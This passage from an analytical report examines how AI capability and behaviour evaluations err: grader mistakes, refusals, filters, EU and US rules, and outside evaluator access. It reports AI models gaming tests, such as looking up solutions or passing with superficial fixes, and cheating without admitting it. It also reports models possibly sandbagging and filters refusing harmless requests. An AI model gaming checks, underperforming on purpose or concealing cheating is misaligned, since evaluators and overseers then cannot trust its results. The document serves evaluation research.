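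Another remedy is a positive control, a model already known to have the capability. The evaluator runs the same procedure on it and measures how often the procedure detects the capability. If it does so in only half of the attempts, a negative result for a new model is weak evidence that the capability is absent. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never report the result. Even with a control, the new model may recognise the test and deliberately underperform when the reference model did not. The procedure would then seem more sensitive than it is, and the evaluator would trust the negative result too much.

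## Wrongly scored answers and wrongly blocked requests

Mistakes in scoring single answers affect the verdict on the whole model differently depending on the kind of test. A capability test measures what a model can do, so a high score is a sign of danger. A behaviour test measures what a model tends to do, such as whether it refuses dangerous requests or cheats at its work, and a high score usually means it behaves well.

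| Grader's mistake | Capability test | Behaviour test |
|---|---|---|
| Scores a bad answer as good | The model looks more dangerous | The model looks safer |
| Scores a good answer as bad | The model looks less dangerous | The model looks less safe |

If "good" is the positive class, both mistakes in the top row are false positives, but one could cause a false alarm and the other false reassurance.

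### Tasks solved by a shortcut

An automatic grader usually checks a model's result, not how the model got it. In many hacking exercises, the model has to find a secret string, and the grader checks only whether it submitted the right one. In late 2025, CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, searched its old test logs for successes the models had not earned. On Cybench, a set of 40 such exercises from past competitions, it found that GPT-5 had looked up a solution online in three cases and o3 in one. On SWE-bench Verified, where models repair real software, o4-mini passed five of 498 tasks with changes that satisfied the automatic checks without properly fixing the fault, which raised its score by one percentage point.

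Some cases are harder to classify. On another test, GPT-4o was supposed to disable a server by exploiting a particular flaw. It overwhelmed the server with data instead, and the grader counted the task as solved. The server did go down, but the result is a false success if the evaluator wants to know whether the model can exploit known flaws.

With stronger models, a test's result can depend mostly on how shortcuts are scored. METR (2026) measured the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating than it had for any other public model it had tested with the same software. It normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. Counting the same attempts as successes gave more than 270 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, but the confidence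 interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours because several of the most informative long tasks then had no data.

Counting every cheat as a failure can underestimate a model, since it might have been able to do the task honestly. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was below OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement.

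### Successes that the grader missed

Graders also reject correct answers. According to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Claude Opus 4.5 initially scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether models can reproduce published research results. A researcher then found that the grader had rejected 96.12 when the expected answer was 96.124991…, that some instructions were ambiguous, and that some tasks involved chance, so their results could not be reproduced exactly. After Anthropic fixed these faults and gave the model less restrictive supporting software, the score rose to 95%. The grader may not account for the whole 53-point increase, since the software changed too.

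Anthropic's rule of thumb is that if a strong model fails all of 100 attempts at a task, the cause is more likely a broken task than an incapable model. Anthropic recommends writing a reference solution, a known correct answer that the grader must accept. Checking for broken tasks matters a great deal when a test is used to rule out a dangerous capability, because people are most reassured when the model fails every attempt.

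Such faults are common. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) examined ten popular tests and found that seven had flawed methods of checking whether a model had succeeded. In one section of OSWorld, a test of computer use, faulty checking code led evaluators to underestimate performance by 28%, according to *Measurement Without Validity* (2026). Researchers at the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reviewed 6,390 transcripts of their own tests and found that refusals and faults in tool use had affected the quality of the results.

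A refusal isn't a wrong answer, but many graders score it as one. In its report on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI therefore gives two scores for several biology tests, one counting refusals as failures and the other counting them as successes:

| Test | Refusals as failures | Refusals as successes | Indicative threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published laboratory protocols | 41.36% | 45.37% | 54% |
| Tacit laboratory knowledge | 63.33% | 90.00% | 80% |
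| Unpublished laboratory protocols | 48.44% | 63.46% | 36.4% |

Counting refusals as successes changes the result only for tacit knowledge, a multiple-choice test with 60 questions. Astra answered 38 correctly and refused 16. Counting all 16 as successes is generous, but Astra would have needed only 10 of them to reach the threshold. It correctly answered 38 of the 44 questions it didn't refuse, or 86%, so 10 out of 16 seems likely unless the refused questions were much harder. OpenAI accepts that Astra is above the threshold on this test, though it thinks the test may have become too easy to be useful.

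### How far a grader can move a score

Let p be the share of tasks that a model truly solves, s the share of real successes that the grader accepts, and f the share of failures that it accepts by mistake. The reported score is then

s × p + f × (1 − p).

Suppose a model solves 10% of tasks. A grader that accepts 95% of real successes and 5% of failures gives it a score of 14% (9.5% + 4.5%), and almost a third of the successes it counts are actually failures. A grader that rejects 30% of real successes and accepts no failures gives it a score of 7%. The first score leads to a false alarm if the threshold is 12%, and the second leads to a missed capability if the threshold is 8%.

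The error also changes with the model's ability:

| Tasks truly solved | Score if the grader accepts 95% of successes and 5% of failures | Score if it accepts 70% of successes and no failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.9% | 0.7% |
| 10% | 14% | 7% |
| 50% | 50% | 35% |
| 90% | 86% | 63% |

A weak model produces mostly failures, so wrongly accepting even a small share of them inflates its score. A strong model produces mostly successes, so the ones that the grader wrongly rejects have a larger effect on its score. In the middle column, the two kinds of mistake cancel out at 50%, so an accurate score doesn't prove that the grader is accurate. An evaluator who has measured s and f can work backwards from the score (14% minus 5%, divided by 90%, gives 10%).

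Scoring rules can make the problem worse. Evaluators often credit a model with a task if any of several attempts succeeds, as Anthropic did in its 2023 autonomy tests. If the grader accepts 5% of failures and its mistakes are independent, a model that cannot do the task has a 40% chance of getting credit for it in ten attempts. Missed successes matter less under this rule. A model that succeeds on 10% of attempts would get credit within ten attempts 65% of the time with a perfect grader, and 52% of the time with one that misses 30% of successes.

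However, the mistakes are often not independent. CAISI found that several models had exploited loopholes in the same few tasks. More attempts won't create a loophole in a task that has none, or get a correct answer accepted if the grader rejects every correct answer.

### When a high score is reassuring

In a behaviour test, the same leniency hides harmful answers. Suppose a model answers 90% of prompts acceptably and 10% harmfully. A grader that accepts every good answer and 30% of the harmful ones will pass 93% of all answers, so the measured rate of harmful answers will be 7% instead of 10%.

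One well-documented case of bad conduct scored as good comes from τ-bench, in which an AI agent deals with simulated customers. It isn't a safety test, but a high score is good news, as in most behaviour tests. *Measurement Without Validity* reports that agents that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks. A company that relied on this test could have approved a customer service agent that ignored customers.

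The opposite mistake appears in the *Grader Comparison Report* from Failure First, a small independent project. The report compared simple keyword rules with an AI judge in deciding whether models had complied with a request or refused it. For 37 of GPT-5.2-pro's 63 answers, the rules scored the answer as compliance and the AI judge scored it as a refusal. The rules look for stock phrases such as "I cannot", and newer models often refuse in less predictable language. If the judge was right about all 37, these mistakes alone added 59 percentage points to the model's apparent rate of compliance. The judge can also be wrong, and 63 answers is a small sample, but a disagreement this large is a good reason not to trust the keyword rules.

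Failure First uses "false positive" for a refusal that the rules mistake for compliance, which makes the model look worse than it is. Promptfoo's *Preventing False Positives*, a guide to software for similar tests, defines the term as a case marked as passing when it should have failed "or vice versa". Passing here means that the model broke no rule. Promptfoo's main definition is therefore the opposite of Failure First's, and "or vice versa" extends it to mistakes in both directions. If a developer follows this guide and reports fewer false positives, readers can't tell whether the model used to look too safe or too dangerous.

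The same mistake can also be a false negative in one test and a false positive in another. CAISI warned that "false negatives" were possible in its search for cheating, meaning cheats that its search tool had missed. Each missed cheat is a false positive in the capability score, because the grader looks for solutions and has counted the cheat as one.

According to CyberScoop, UK AISI reported in July 2026 that every model it had tested for cheating in hacking exercises had tried to cheat, and that models did not reliably admit it when asked. An evaluator who relied on their answers would score some cheating as honest work.

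Other behaviour tests count instances of bad conduct, so a low score is reassuring. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. A false positive in this test would be an honest run recorded as cheating. If a grader wrongly flagged 1% of honest runs, a model that never cheated would score about 1%, which is worse than Astra's 0.8%.

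OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives an even smaller number, estimating from automatic labels that 8.6 in every 100,000 of the model's conversation turns would break the company's harassment rules. If the labelling system wrongly flagged only one harmless turn in 10,000, it would produce about 10 false reports per 100,000 turns, more than the whole estimate. OpenAI cautions that the labels may be imprecise for rare behaviour and uses the figures mainly to compare one model with another, which is safer because the same labelling errors affect both.

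### Requests that a filter blocks

A content filter checks both users' requests and a model's answers. Its false positives are harmless exchanges that it blocks, and its false negatives are dangerous ones that it lets through. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which describes filters for Anthropic's models, reports that an earlier system refused 0.38% of real traffic and the new one refuses 0.05%. A United Nations University blog post calls the second figure a "false positive rate", but some of those refusals may be correct. If one in five is, the false positive rate is about 0.04%. The difference is small because nearly all traffic is harmless. Neither the refusal rate nor the false positive rate measures how many dangerous requests get through.

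How much a filter's false positive affects a user depends on what the system does with the flagged request. Anthropic's system first runs a check that uses little compute, which flags about 5.5% of exchanges according to UNU, and sends those to a more accurate check. Anthropic explains that it can accept more false positives from the first check because the system escalates flagged exchanges instead of refusing them. If the final refusal rate is 0.05%, the second check clears about 99% of what the first one flags, and most users whose requests were flagged will never know.

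OpenAI's report on GPT-6 Astra gives rates for both kinds of mistake. SecureBio tested the model with safeguards on, using biology requests it had sorted into harmless ones and ones the model should refuse. Astra failed to refuse 17.1% of the requests it should have refused (false negatives), compared with 33.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also refused 4.7% of the harmless requests (false positives), compared with 1% for Sol. These rates aren't comparable with Anthropic's 0.05%, because most ordinary traffic has nothing to do with biology and is unlikely to trigger a filter.

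The same report contains the capability results for biology, where a false positive would mean that OpenAI had overrated Astra's biological skills. In the safeguards section, a false positive is a needlessly refused biologist, and the percentages count requests. A reader who applies those percentages to the capability results might wrongly conclude that there is a 4.7% chance that OpenAI has overrated Astra's skills and a 17.1% chance that its tests have missed a dangerous capability. A false positive about capability would also be a much bigger mistake than one refusal, since it could lead OpenAI to restrict every user without need.

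OpenAI doesn't use "false positive" for SecureBio's figures, which makes this misreading less likely. The term "recall" is more likely to be misread. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for capability tests with high recall, so a reader might look for evidence of it in the Preparedness chapter of the GPT-5.6 report. That chapter gives recall figures of 94.8% for biology and 80.6% for cybersecurity, but these are the shares of high-risk examples that OpenAI's conversation monitor flagged in a deliberately difficult set. In *What Did We Actually Measure?* (2026), Batalis, a biochemist who studies AI policy, suggests asking in such cases what the evaluators measured and which claims that supports. The 94.8% supports a claim about how well the monitor spots risky conversations, but not about how well capability tests spot dangerous models. It isn't enough to judge the monitor either, because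 OpenAI gives no precision or false positive rate beside it, and a monitor that flagged every conversation would have a recall of 100%.

### Testing with and without safeguards

If a filter is on during a capability test, each request it correctly blocks counts as a failed task. This effect was large in OpenAI's tests of one kind of cybersecurity work, building a demonstration attack to prove that a flaw is real. With ordinary safeguards, Astra completed 2.4% of these tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol 5%. With the looser safeguards that OpenAI offers to vetted defenders, Astra completed 92% and Sol 90%. The lower figures describe what ordinary users can get from the models. Someone who read them as capability scores would think that both models were nearly incapable of this work, and that Astra, the newer model, was worse at it.

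*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should publish results from tests both with and without safeguards. Tests without safeguards estimate what an attacker could do after stealing the model or defeating its protections, while tests with safeguards show whether those protections work. A model that has dangerous capabilities but reliably refuses harmful requests may be safe to offer as an online service, but publishing its weights would be dangerous. A model that has few such capabilities and refuses nothing may be harmless for now, but its developer needs better safeguards before building a stronger one.

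*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025), a summary of work by Bowen and colleagues, compares four models, all now old, on chemistry knowledge and compliance with dangerous chemistry requests. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both answered 70–75% of the knowledge questions correctly, so a knowledge test alone would not have separated them. But GPT-4o complied with 50% of the dangerous requests, while o1 complied with fewer than 15%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro also complied with fewer than 15%, so compliance alone would not have distinguished them from o1, although they answered only 55% and 45% of the knowledge questions correctly. Bowen and colleagues had no access to versions without safeguards, so they tested knowledge with questions mild enough not to trigger refusals.

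A test without safeguards needs a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, and a developer's description of a version doesn't prove that it never refuses. Bowen and colleagues note that Meta's Llama models still refused some requests in tests that Meta reported as "without guardrails." Even a version that never refuses may not show the model's full ability. On a task about predicting how mutations affect a human protein, the ordinary version of OpenAI's Astra scored 0.40, while a version trained only to be helpful scored 0.35. On a task about how coronaviruses enter cells, the helpful version scored slightly higher, at 0.45 against 0.42. Both versions scored well below OpenAI's provisional thresholds of 0.60 and 0.75. If the scores had been closer to the thresholds, testing only one version could have missed a capability.

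## The EU code and US guidance: error described without the two terms

Regulators also have to allow for the fact that tests can produce wrong results. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include a model helping people build weapons or escaping human control. The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, published in July 2025, describes how a company can meet these duties. Signing the code is voluntary. Signatories gain a "presumption of conformity" with the Act, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, although under the code's own terms following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The Commission's enforcement was due to begin on August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview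 of the Code of Practice* (2025).

The chapter describes causes of a wrong result without using the terms "false positive" or "false negative." Most of those causes lead to missed capabilities.

### Estimates that are too low

Signatories must use elicitation methods that minimise "the risk of under-elicitation" and the risk that a model deliberately underperforms. They must elicit capabilities at least as skilfully as the people likely to misuse the model could. They must also commit enough engineering resources to find software bugs and refusals "which might lead to artificially lowered capability estimates". The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares these requirements with what eight developers report. The measures it lists include flexible token limits in cyber tests and, in weapons tests, crediting the model if any of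 five attempts succeeds.

The chapter has no matching phrase about artificially raised estimates, but its glossary covers some causes of false alarms under "internal validity", meaning that a result is accurate within the test itself. For example, evaluators can show internal validity by keeping test questions out of the training data, since a model that remembers the answers will score too high.

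After release, the rules again focus on missed capabilities. A signatory must update its report to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, if it has reason to think its justification for accepting the risk no longer holds. This could happen because better test methods show that the first assessment was materially inaccurate. A company that discovers a false alarm has no such duty, because its justification still holds. That priority seems reasonable, since the company pays for the unneeded safeguards and will want to remove them anyway.

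It does make one other requirement harder to meet. When signatories decide whether a risk is acceptable, they must include a safety margin that takes account of under-elicitation and of the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". This is the closest the chapter comes to an error rate, because measuring accuracy means counting past mistakes. But a missed capability may come to light only when somebody uses it. Signatories must report serious incidents, within two days if their model contributed to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A false alarm causes no incident, and neither does a missed capability that nobody exploits, so the historical record will leave out many errors of both kinds. (The code also mentions "near misses", but these are incidents that almost happened, not capabilities that a test almost missed.)

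The AI Office can check for some errors itself, because signatories must give it at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs for each relevant evaluation. If refusals have spoiled half of the transcripts, five samples have a 97% chance of including a spoiled one, but the chance falls to 41% if only a tenth are spoiled. The AI Office can ask for more samples.

### Significance and power, but of what?

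The glossary also lists "measuring statistical significance and statistical power" as a way to show internal validity. It doesn't specify which hypothesis the evaluator should test or how high the power should be.

Two developers could therefore both report "5% significance and 80% power" for a study of whether a model helps novices, and both would satisfy the glossary, even though their chances of missing help at the level of concern differ. That chance is 20% if the developer presumed no help and 5% if it presumed help at that level.

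The code's default is against release when there is doubt, because a signatory may proceed only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. But that determination depends on tests for which the code states no default. Even under this rule, a developer could presume that its model doesn't help, find no significant effect, and give this as the reason the risk is acceptable. The AI Office would have a chance to object, because the developer must send it a detailed justification that includes the safety margin.

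For each of four risks specified in the code (weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation), signatories must define at least one level of capability that the model has not reached. In every full assessment, they therefore rule out at least four levels, any of which the model could turn out to have reached.

### Models that count as "similarly safe or safer"

The code excuses some models from part of this scrutiny. With regard to a particular risk, a signatory may treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model if three conditions hold:

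- The signatory foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm.
- On every relevant lightweight benchmark, the new model scores no higher than the reference model, within "a negligible margin of error".
- No known difference between the models, and no other evidence, suggests a material increase in risk.

A reference model must normally have been through the code's full assessment with an acceptable result. But a model that was on the market before the code came out can also be a reference model if the signatory knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. If the developer of such a model missed a capability, a new model with the same capability would match it and qualify.

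The developer of a qualifying model still has to evaluate it and report to the AI Office, but doesn't have to bring in independent evaluators before release, give outside researchers free access afterwards, or publish a summary of the report. If the model qualifies for every risk, the developer can also skip the six-monthly updates to the report.

A developer that wrongly classifies a riskier model as similarly safe therefore avoids the outside checks most likely to reveal the mistake. If the reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another one or comply in full, so the exemption can continue after the mistake is discovered. Wrongly treating a similar model as different has less serious consequences. The developer has to arrange outside tests, for which the code suggests at least 20 business days, and do more paperwork, but it doesn't have to add safeguards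 because of that mistake alone.

Under this rule, safety would naturally be the positive class, since the developer is looking for models that resemble a safe one. An official who complained of "false positives" would probably mean riskier models that had wrongly been spared outside scrutiny. In most writing about dangerous-capability evaluations, the same term would mean harmless models flagged as dangerous.

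How often each mistake happens depends on the margin, and the code has two margins that work in opposite directions. The "negligible margin of error" lets the new model score slightly higher than the reference. The code also calls for "a sufficiently wide safety margin" to allow for measurement error, which would mean requiring the new model to score lower than the reference. The code doesn't specify the size of either margin.

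Suppose that each model answers 200 benchmark questions, that chance affects the two scores independently, and that the reference model can truly answer half of such questions. Suppose also that being five percentage points better would make a model materially riskier. The table shows how often three different models would meet the condition on one benchmark:

| Condition for the new model's score | Truly 5 points better | Equally able | Truly 10 points worse |
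|---|---|---|---|
| At most 2 points above the reference | 29% | 67% | 99% |
| No higher than the reference | 17% | 52% | 98% |
| At least 8 points below the reference | 0.5% | 6% | 68% |

The wide margin excludes almost every riskier model, but also almost every equally able one. Requiring the new model to meet the condition on several benchmarks has a similar effect. With three independent benchmarks and the middle rule, the riskier model qualifies 0.5% of the time and the equally able one 14%. Keeping both error rates low requires more questions, which makes the benchmarks less lightweight.

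Adding questions won't reveal the new model's advantage if it appears only with better elicitation. McFadyen and colleagues found that the benefit of a larger token limit varied widely between models. Two models could therefore score the same on a quick benchmark but perform very differently when a determined attacker uses them.

Small differences can also add up. The code lets signatories disregard "minor increases in capabilities" that don't materially raise the risk, and a model that qualifies can apparently become the next reference model once its developer has completed the rest of the assessment. If ten successive models each scored one point higher than the one before, the tenth would be ten points above the original reference model. The developer would have evaluated all ten, which limits the danger, but outside evaluators might not have seen any of them.

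In a separate comparison for security, the code exempts a developer from the commitment to protect a model's weights if the model is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. The exemption makes sense if the comparison is right, because a thief could download the better model instead. If the developer has missed a capability in its own model, it may leave the weights poorly protected even though the model is more dangerous than the downloadable one.

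### How the wording changed

The European Commission's second draft of the code, from December 2024, already used the same language. Its rules on risk assessment don't use "false positive" or "false negative" either. They call for elicitation that will "minimise the risk of under-estimation", where the final version has "under-elicitation". Under-elicitation is only one cause of under-estimation. A grader that rejects correct answers also makes an evaluator underestimate a model, even if the elicitation has no faults. The change probably matters little, since the final code deals with such faults elsewhere, but "under-estimation" was closer to what other writers call a false negative.

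The exemption for similar models changed more. Under the second draft, a signatory could evaluate a new model in less depth if most AI safety researchers would expect it to have "a very similar risk profile" to another model. A developer that wrongly judged two models similar could have skipped the test that would have revealed the capability. In the final code, the same error mainly removes checks by outsiders. The name for these models also changed, from "Safely derived models" in METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based on the third draft, to "Similarly safe or safer models" in the version that METR (2025) updated in August. The earlier name suggests a model built from a safe one, while the later name is based on a comparison.

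The second draft also proposed numerical targets. A developer would state the uncertainty of every evaluation in its report, and three-quarters of the evaluations would have high internal and external validity. Half of the evaluations for the highest level of risk would have been reproduced. The developer would spend 75% as many engineering hours on elicitation as on its largest project unrelated to safety.

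None of these targets limited how often a test could be wrong. An evaluator can spend many hours on elicitation, report the uncertainty honestly, and still miss a large share of dangerous models. The targets would at least have made careless testing easier to spot. LexisNexis (2025) reported that the Commission removed them in the third draft, in March 2025, to give developers more flexibility in meeting the code's aims. Inference Magazine's *The uphill battle to “mitigate the risks”* (2025) counted 107 uses of "appropriate" in that draft's safety section and asked who would decide what the word meant.

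### NIST's cheap tests and costly tests

The main American guidance on these tests is also a draft. The US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), released the second version of its voluntary guidelines, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (AI 800-1), in January 2025.

NIST's guidance suggests that developers consider starting with automated or otherwise inexpensive tests "to indicate that a model lacks dangerous capabilities". If the results are inconclusive or point to a risk, developers should move on to more expensive, precise tests. This resembles OpenAI's procedure and has the same weakness, since a dangerous model that is cleared by the first test never reaches the second. NIST's version is somewhat safer because inconclusive results lead to the second test, as well as alarming ones. How much safer depends on how many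 results the developer is willing to call inconclusive.

NIST describes a false positive without using the term. It says early benchmarks that take few resources to run may suggest that a model has dangerous capabilities, but "this concern may not be substantiated" under more realistic conditions. It does not describe as directly the opposite error, in which such a benchmark fails to detect a dangerous capability. But it tells developers to get the best performance they can from the model and to allow for any gap between their own effort and what an attacker could manage.

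A cheap test can be good at ruling out danger if its tasks are much easier than causing the harm in question. In one of NIST's examples, evaluators ask a model to find serious security flaws in short snippets of code. A model that can't do this is unlikely to find them in realistic software. Such a test will produce many false alarms, because many harmless models can also find flaws in snippets, but the more expensive tests can identify those.

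NIST also suggests testing single steps of a longer task. If an attack requires a certain step and the model succeeds at it 2% of the time, the model can't complete the whole attack alone more than 2% of the time, however good it is at the other steps. That limit doesn't apply if the user can do the step without help. Such cases are common because models, as NIST points out, often help with only some of the tasks that lead to harm.

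Both arguments depend on knowing which tasks are easy for a model, and people cannot reliably judge this from how difficult a task seems to them. A low score may also mean that the task is broken, so an evaluator who plans to stop testing after a low score should first check that a capable model can pass the task.

The guidelines may never be finalized. The Institute wrote the draft partly under an executive order that President Trump revoked five days after the draft came out. Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk*, an entry in a database of regulation, gives their status as "processing consultation" and lists no step after March 15, 2025, when the comment period closed.

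The Institute has since become CAISI, and its newer guidance is mostly about measurement. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until March 31, 2026 on another draft, AI 800-2, meant to make benchmark tests more valid, transparent and reproducible. In AI 800-3, NIST argues that evaluators should explicitly adopt a statistical model to analyse their results. Such a model can show how uncertain a score is, but someone still has to decide how much uncertainty is acceptable before clearing an AI model. The July 2026 best-practice guide from an international network of government AI institutes does not make that decision either, and it puts the interpretation of results outside its scope (NAAIMES, 2026).

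### Should a rule set an error rate?

Neither the EU code nor NIST's draft guidelines state how many missed capabilities or false alarms are tolerable. Two American state laws also set no limit for either error. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk, but lets them choose the thresholds. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, also relies on safety plans that developers write themselves.

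The EU code sets the minimum number of sample transcripts, the interval between updates and the number of days a company has to report a death. A regulator can count all of these, but the rate at which tests miss dangerous capabilities is much harder to observe.

There are good reasons to wait before setting a limit on error rates. CAISI writes that many evaluations "do not precisely articulate what has been measured", and an error rate means little if nobody has said what the test is supposed to detect. A fixed limit could also tie developers to today's methods. Worse, a company might meet a 5% limit on missed capabilities only on paper, by running thousands of trials with a weak prompt, and its clearances would then look more trustworthy than they were.

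Every test has some chance of missing a capability. If the rules don't limit that chance, the developer does so by choosing the number of trials and the score that counts as an alarm. Two companies could accept very different risks and both call their methods appropriate. Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) asked NIST to add risk thresholds to its guidelines. Thresholds would fill part of the gap by defining how much danger is too much, but they wouldn't specify how sure a developer must be that its model is below them.

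The choice is easier if regulators separate errors due to chance from errors due to poor elicitation or unrepresentative tasks. They could limit the first kind now, because anyone with the test plan can calculate how likely it is. A rule might require that a model exactly at the threshold have no more than a 5% chance of being cleared. With a threshold of 1% success, for example, the model would again have to fail 299 times in a row to be cleared.

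No such formula exists for the second kind of error, so a regulator would have to rely on safety margins, tests of models already known to have the capability, and outside evaluators. A limit on chance errors would need to be labeled as covering only those errors, so that nobody mistook 5% for the total risk of missing a capability.

Even without a numerical limit, regulators could require developers to state a test's default hypothesis, the level of ability it is meant to detect, and how often it would clear a model at that level. EU signatories may not have to wait for a new code to do this. According to the European Commission, they already have a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help them apply the current code coherently. The taskforce could agree on a common way to report these figures.

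## Outside evaluators: missed capabilities and limited access

The EU code relies partly on outside evaluators to find errors that a developer's own tests miss. How much they can find depends on the access the developer gives them. UK AISI and another evaluator, Apollo, had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025. Charnock and colleagues argue that wider access would reduce "false negatives", or missed capabilities. They also expect fewer false alarms, since evaluators with more time can repeat a test that gives a surprising result.

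### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues consider how deeply evaluators can examine a model, what the company tells them, and how long they have. With black-box access, an evaluator can send the model requests and read its answers. Grey-box access adds some of what happens inside the model, such as the probability it gives to each possible next token, and lets the evaluator train it further. White-box access opens all of the model's internal workings. The three proposed access levels (AL1 to AL3) combine these with increasing amounts of information:

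| Level | Access to the model | Information about the company's tests | Missed capabilities it could reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, including versions that don't refuse and have no filters | Statements about results and elicitation | Those hidden by refusals or filters |
| AL2 | Grey-box, including training on the evaluator's own data | A detailed description of the methods | Those that prompting alone doesn't bring out |
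| AL3 | White-box | Full reports and transcripts | Those the model conceals or the company's testers misread |

The first two levels allow at least 20 business days, and AL3 allows more.

At AL1, evaluators can also read the model's written reasoning, which may show whether it couldn't do a task or chose not to. But they can try only a tiny share of possible prompts, so the result depends heavily on which ones they think of.

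At AL2, seeing the probabilities can replace many trials. Suppose a dangerous answer consists of five particular tokens, and the model gives each one a 25% probability once it has written those before it. It will then produce the answer about once in 1,024 attempts. An evaluator who can only read the model's answers needs about 3,070 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it, while one who can see the probabilities only has to multiply five numbers. This method doesn't work for a long hacking task, which a model can complete in too many ways to list.

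The case for AL3 is the most tentative. White-box methods have worked best at uncovering harmful behaviour and possible sandbagging in models with public weights, but outside evaluators had not yet tried them on a closed model when Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026. They based their argument for all three levels on earlier research and discussions with experts, and did not count how many missed capabilities evaluators would catch at each level.

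They suggest AL1 for minor updates, AL2 for significant jumps in capability, and AL3 for very large jumps or when a release decision depends on the outside result. This is partly circular, because the developer will usually have to judge the size of the jump beforehand, using the same tests that the outsiders are supposed to check. If those tests miss a large jump, the model may get only the AL1 review, which is the least likely to find it. Choosing some models at random for deeper review would reduce the problem.

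Wider access also has drawbacks. Evaluators who see token probabilities may be able to work out the model's size and parts of its design. Those who train it further will learn ways around its safeguards, and these could help an attacker if leaked. Evaluators who work for several developers might accidentally carry one company's methods to another. The company's staff have to take time to supervise the work, and a long review may delay a release or cover a different version from the one the public gets.

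Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of this with confidentiality agreements, temporary accounts and remote access that doesn't hand over the weights. They consider AL2 "clearly within reach". They also warn that one kind of access can't always replace another. An evaluator who has read everything about the training data may still need to look inside the model to find a hidden behaviour, and an evaluator with only a week won't be able to read a thousand pages of documents.

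### What a reported error rate leaves out

Suppose a developer tells an outsider only that its test has a false positive rate of 4%. If safety is the positive class, the test clears 4% of dangerous models. If danger is the positive class, the outsider learns nothing about missed capabilities, because even a test that never flags any model has a false positive rate of zero.

Charnock and colleagues treat danger as positive, as do Kaur and Vaccaro and colleagues, but an outside evaluator can't be sure that a developer does the same. Promptfoo's guide mainly uses "false positive" for a wrongly reassuring result, though only for single test cases. Many statisticians would also call the Type I error in Feng and colleagues' test a false positive, and that error is a wrongly reassuring verdict on a whole model. These examples show that the reversed meaning exists, but they are too few to show how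 common it is.

Even if danger is the positive class, the outsider needs to know what score triggers an alarm and how hard the evaluators worked on elicitation. Imagine that the developer has tried its test on 50 models known to be harmless and 20 known to be dangerous:

| Test | Harmless models flagged | Dangerous models missed |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm at a score of 40, thorough elicitation | 10 of 50 (20%) | 1 of 20 (5%) |
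| Alarm at a score of 60, thorough elicitation | 2 of 50 (4%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| Alarm at a score of 40, poor elicitation | 2 of 50 (4%) | 9 of 20 (45%) |

A developer that raised the alarm score from 40 to 60 could truthfully announce that it had cut false positives from 20% to 4%. A developer that put less work into elicitation could truthfully announce the same, because every model would score lower. In either case the test would miss eight or nine of the dangerous models instead of one.

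At AL1, the company would tell the outside evaluator something about elicitation. Charnock and colleagues explicitly mention the thresholds only as part of the full reports at AL3, though a good description of methods at AL2 should include them too.

Checking also requires the company to make a claim that could be shown false. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that AI companies' statements about risk are not structured or standardized enough for outsiders to clearly confirm or refute them. She therefore worries that talk of auditing them is premature. She is writing about the risk of losing control of AI, which has no settled methods of measurement, but unclear claims are also a problem for capability tests. An outsider with enough access can check the claim that a test clears a model at the threshold no more than 5% of the time. A company's statement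 that it believes a model is below the threshold is much harder to check, unless the company also says what result would have changed its verdict.

### Unexplained clearances in 2025

Critics made a similar complaint about the test reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published in the first half of 2025. OpenAI wrote that several of its biology tests showed its models "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. Its o3 model matched or substantially beat human experts on three of the four knowledge and troubleshooting tests that OpenAI reported. OpenAI still placed o3 below High, and didn't explain how it interpreted these scores or what score would have changed its conclusion. Anthropic repeatedly pointed out that Claude Sonnet 4, which it cleared for ASL-2, was less capable than Opus 4, but a weaker model could still have been dangerous.

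The clearances may still have been right. Most of these tests are short and require little memory, so they can overstate how useful a model would be in a long project. The later laboratory trial, in which models from mid-2025 gave novices no significant advantage, also suggests that high scores on written questions don't establish that a model would help someone in practice. The critics showed that readers couldn't tell a correct clearance from a missed capability.

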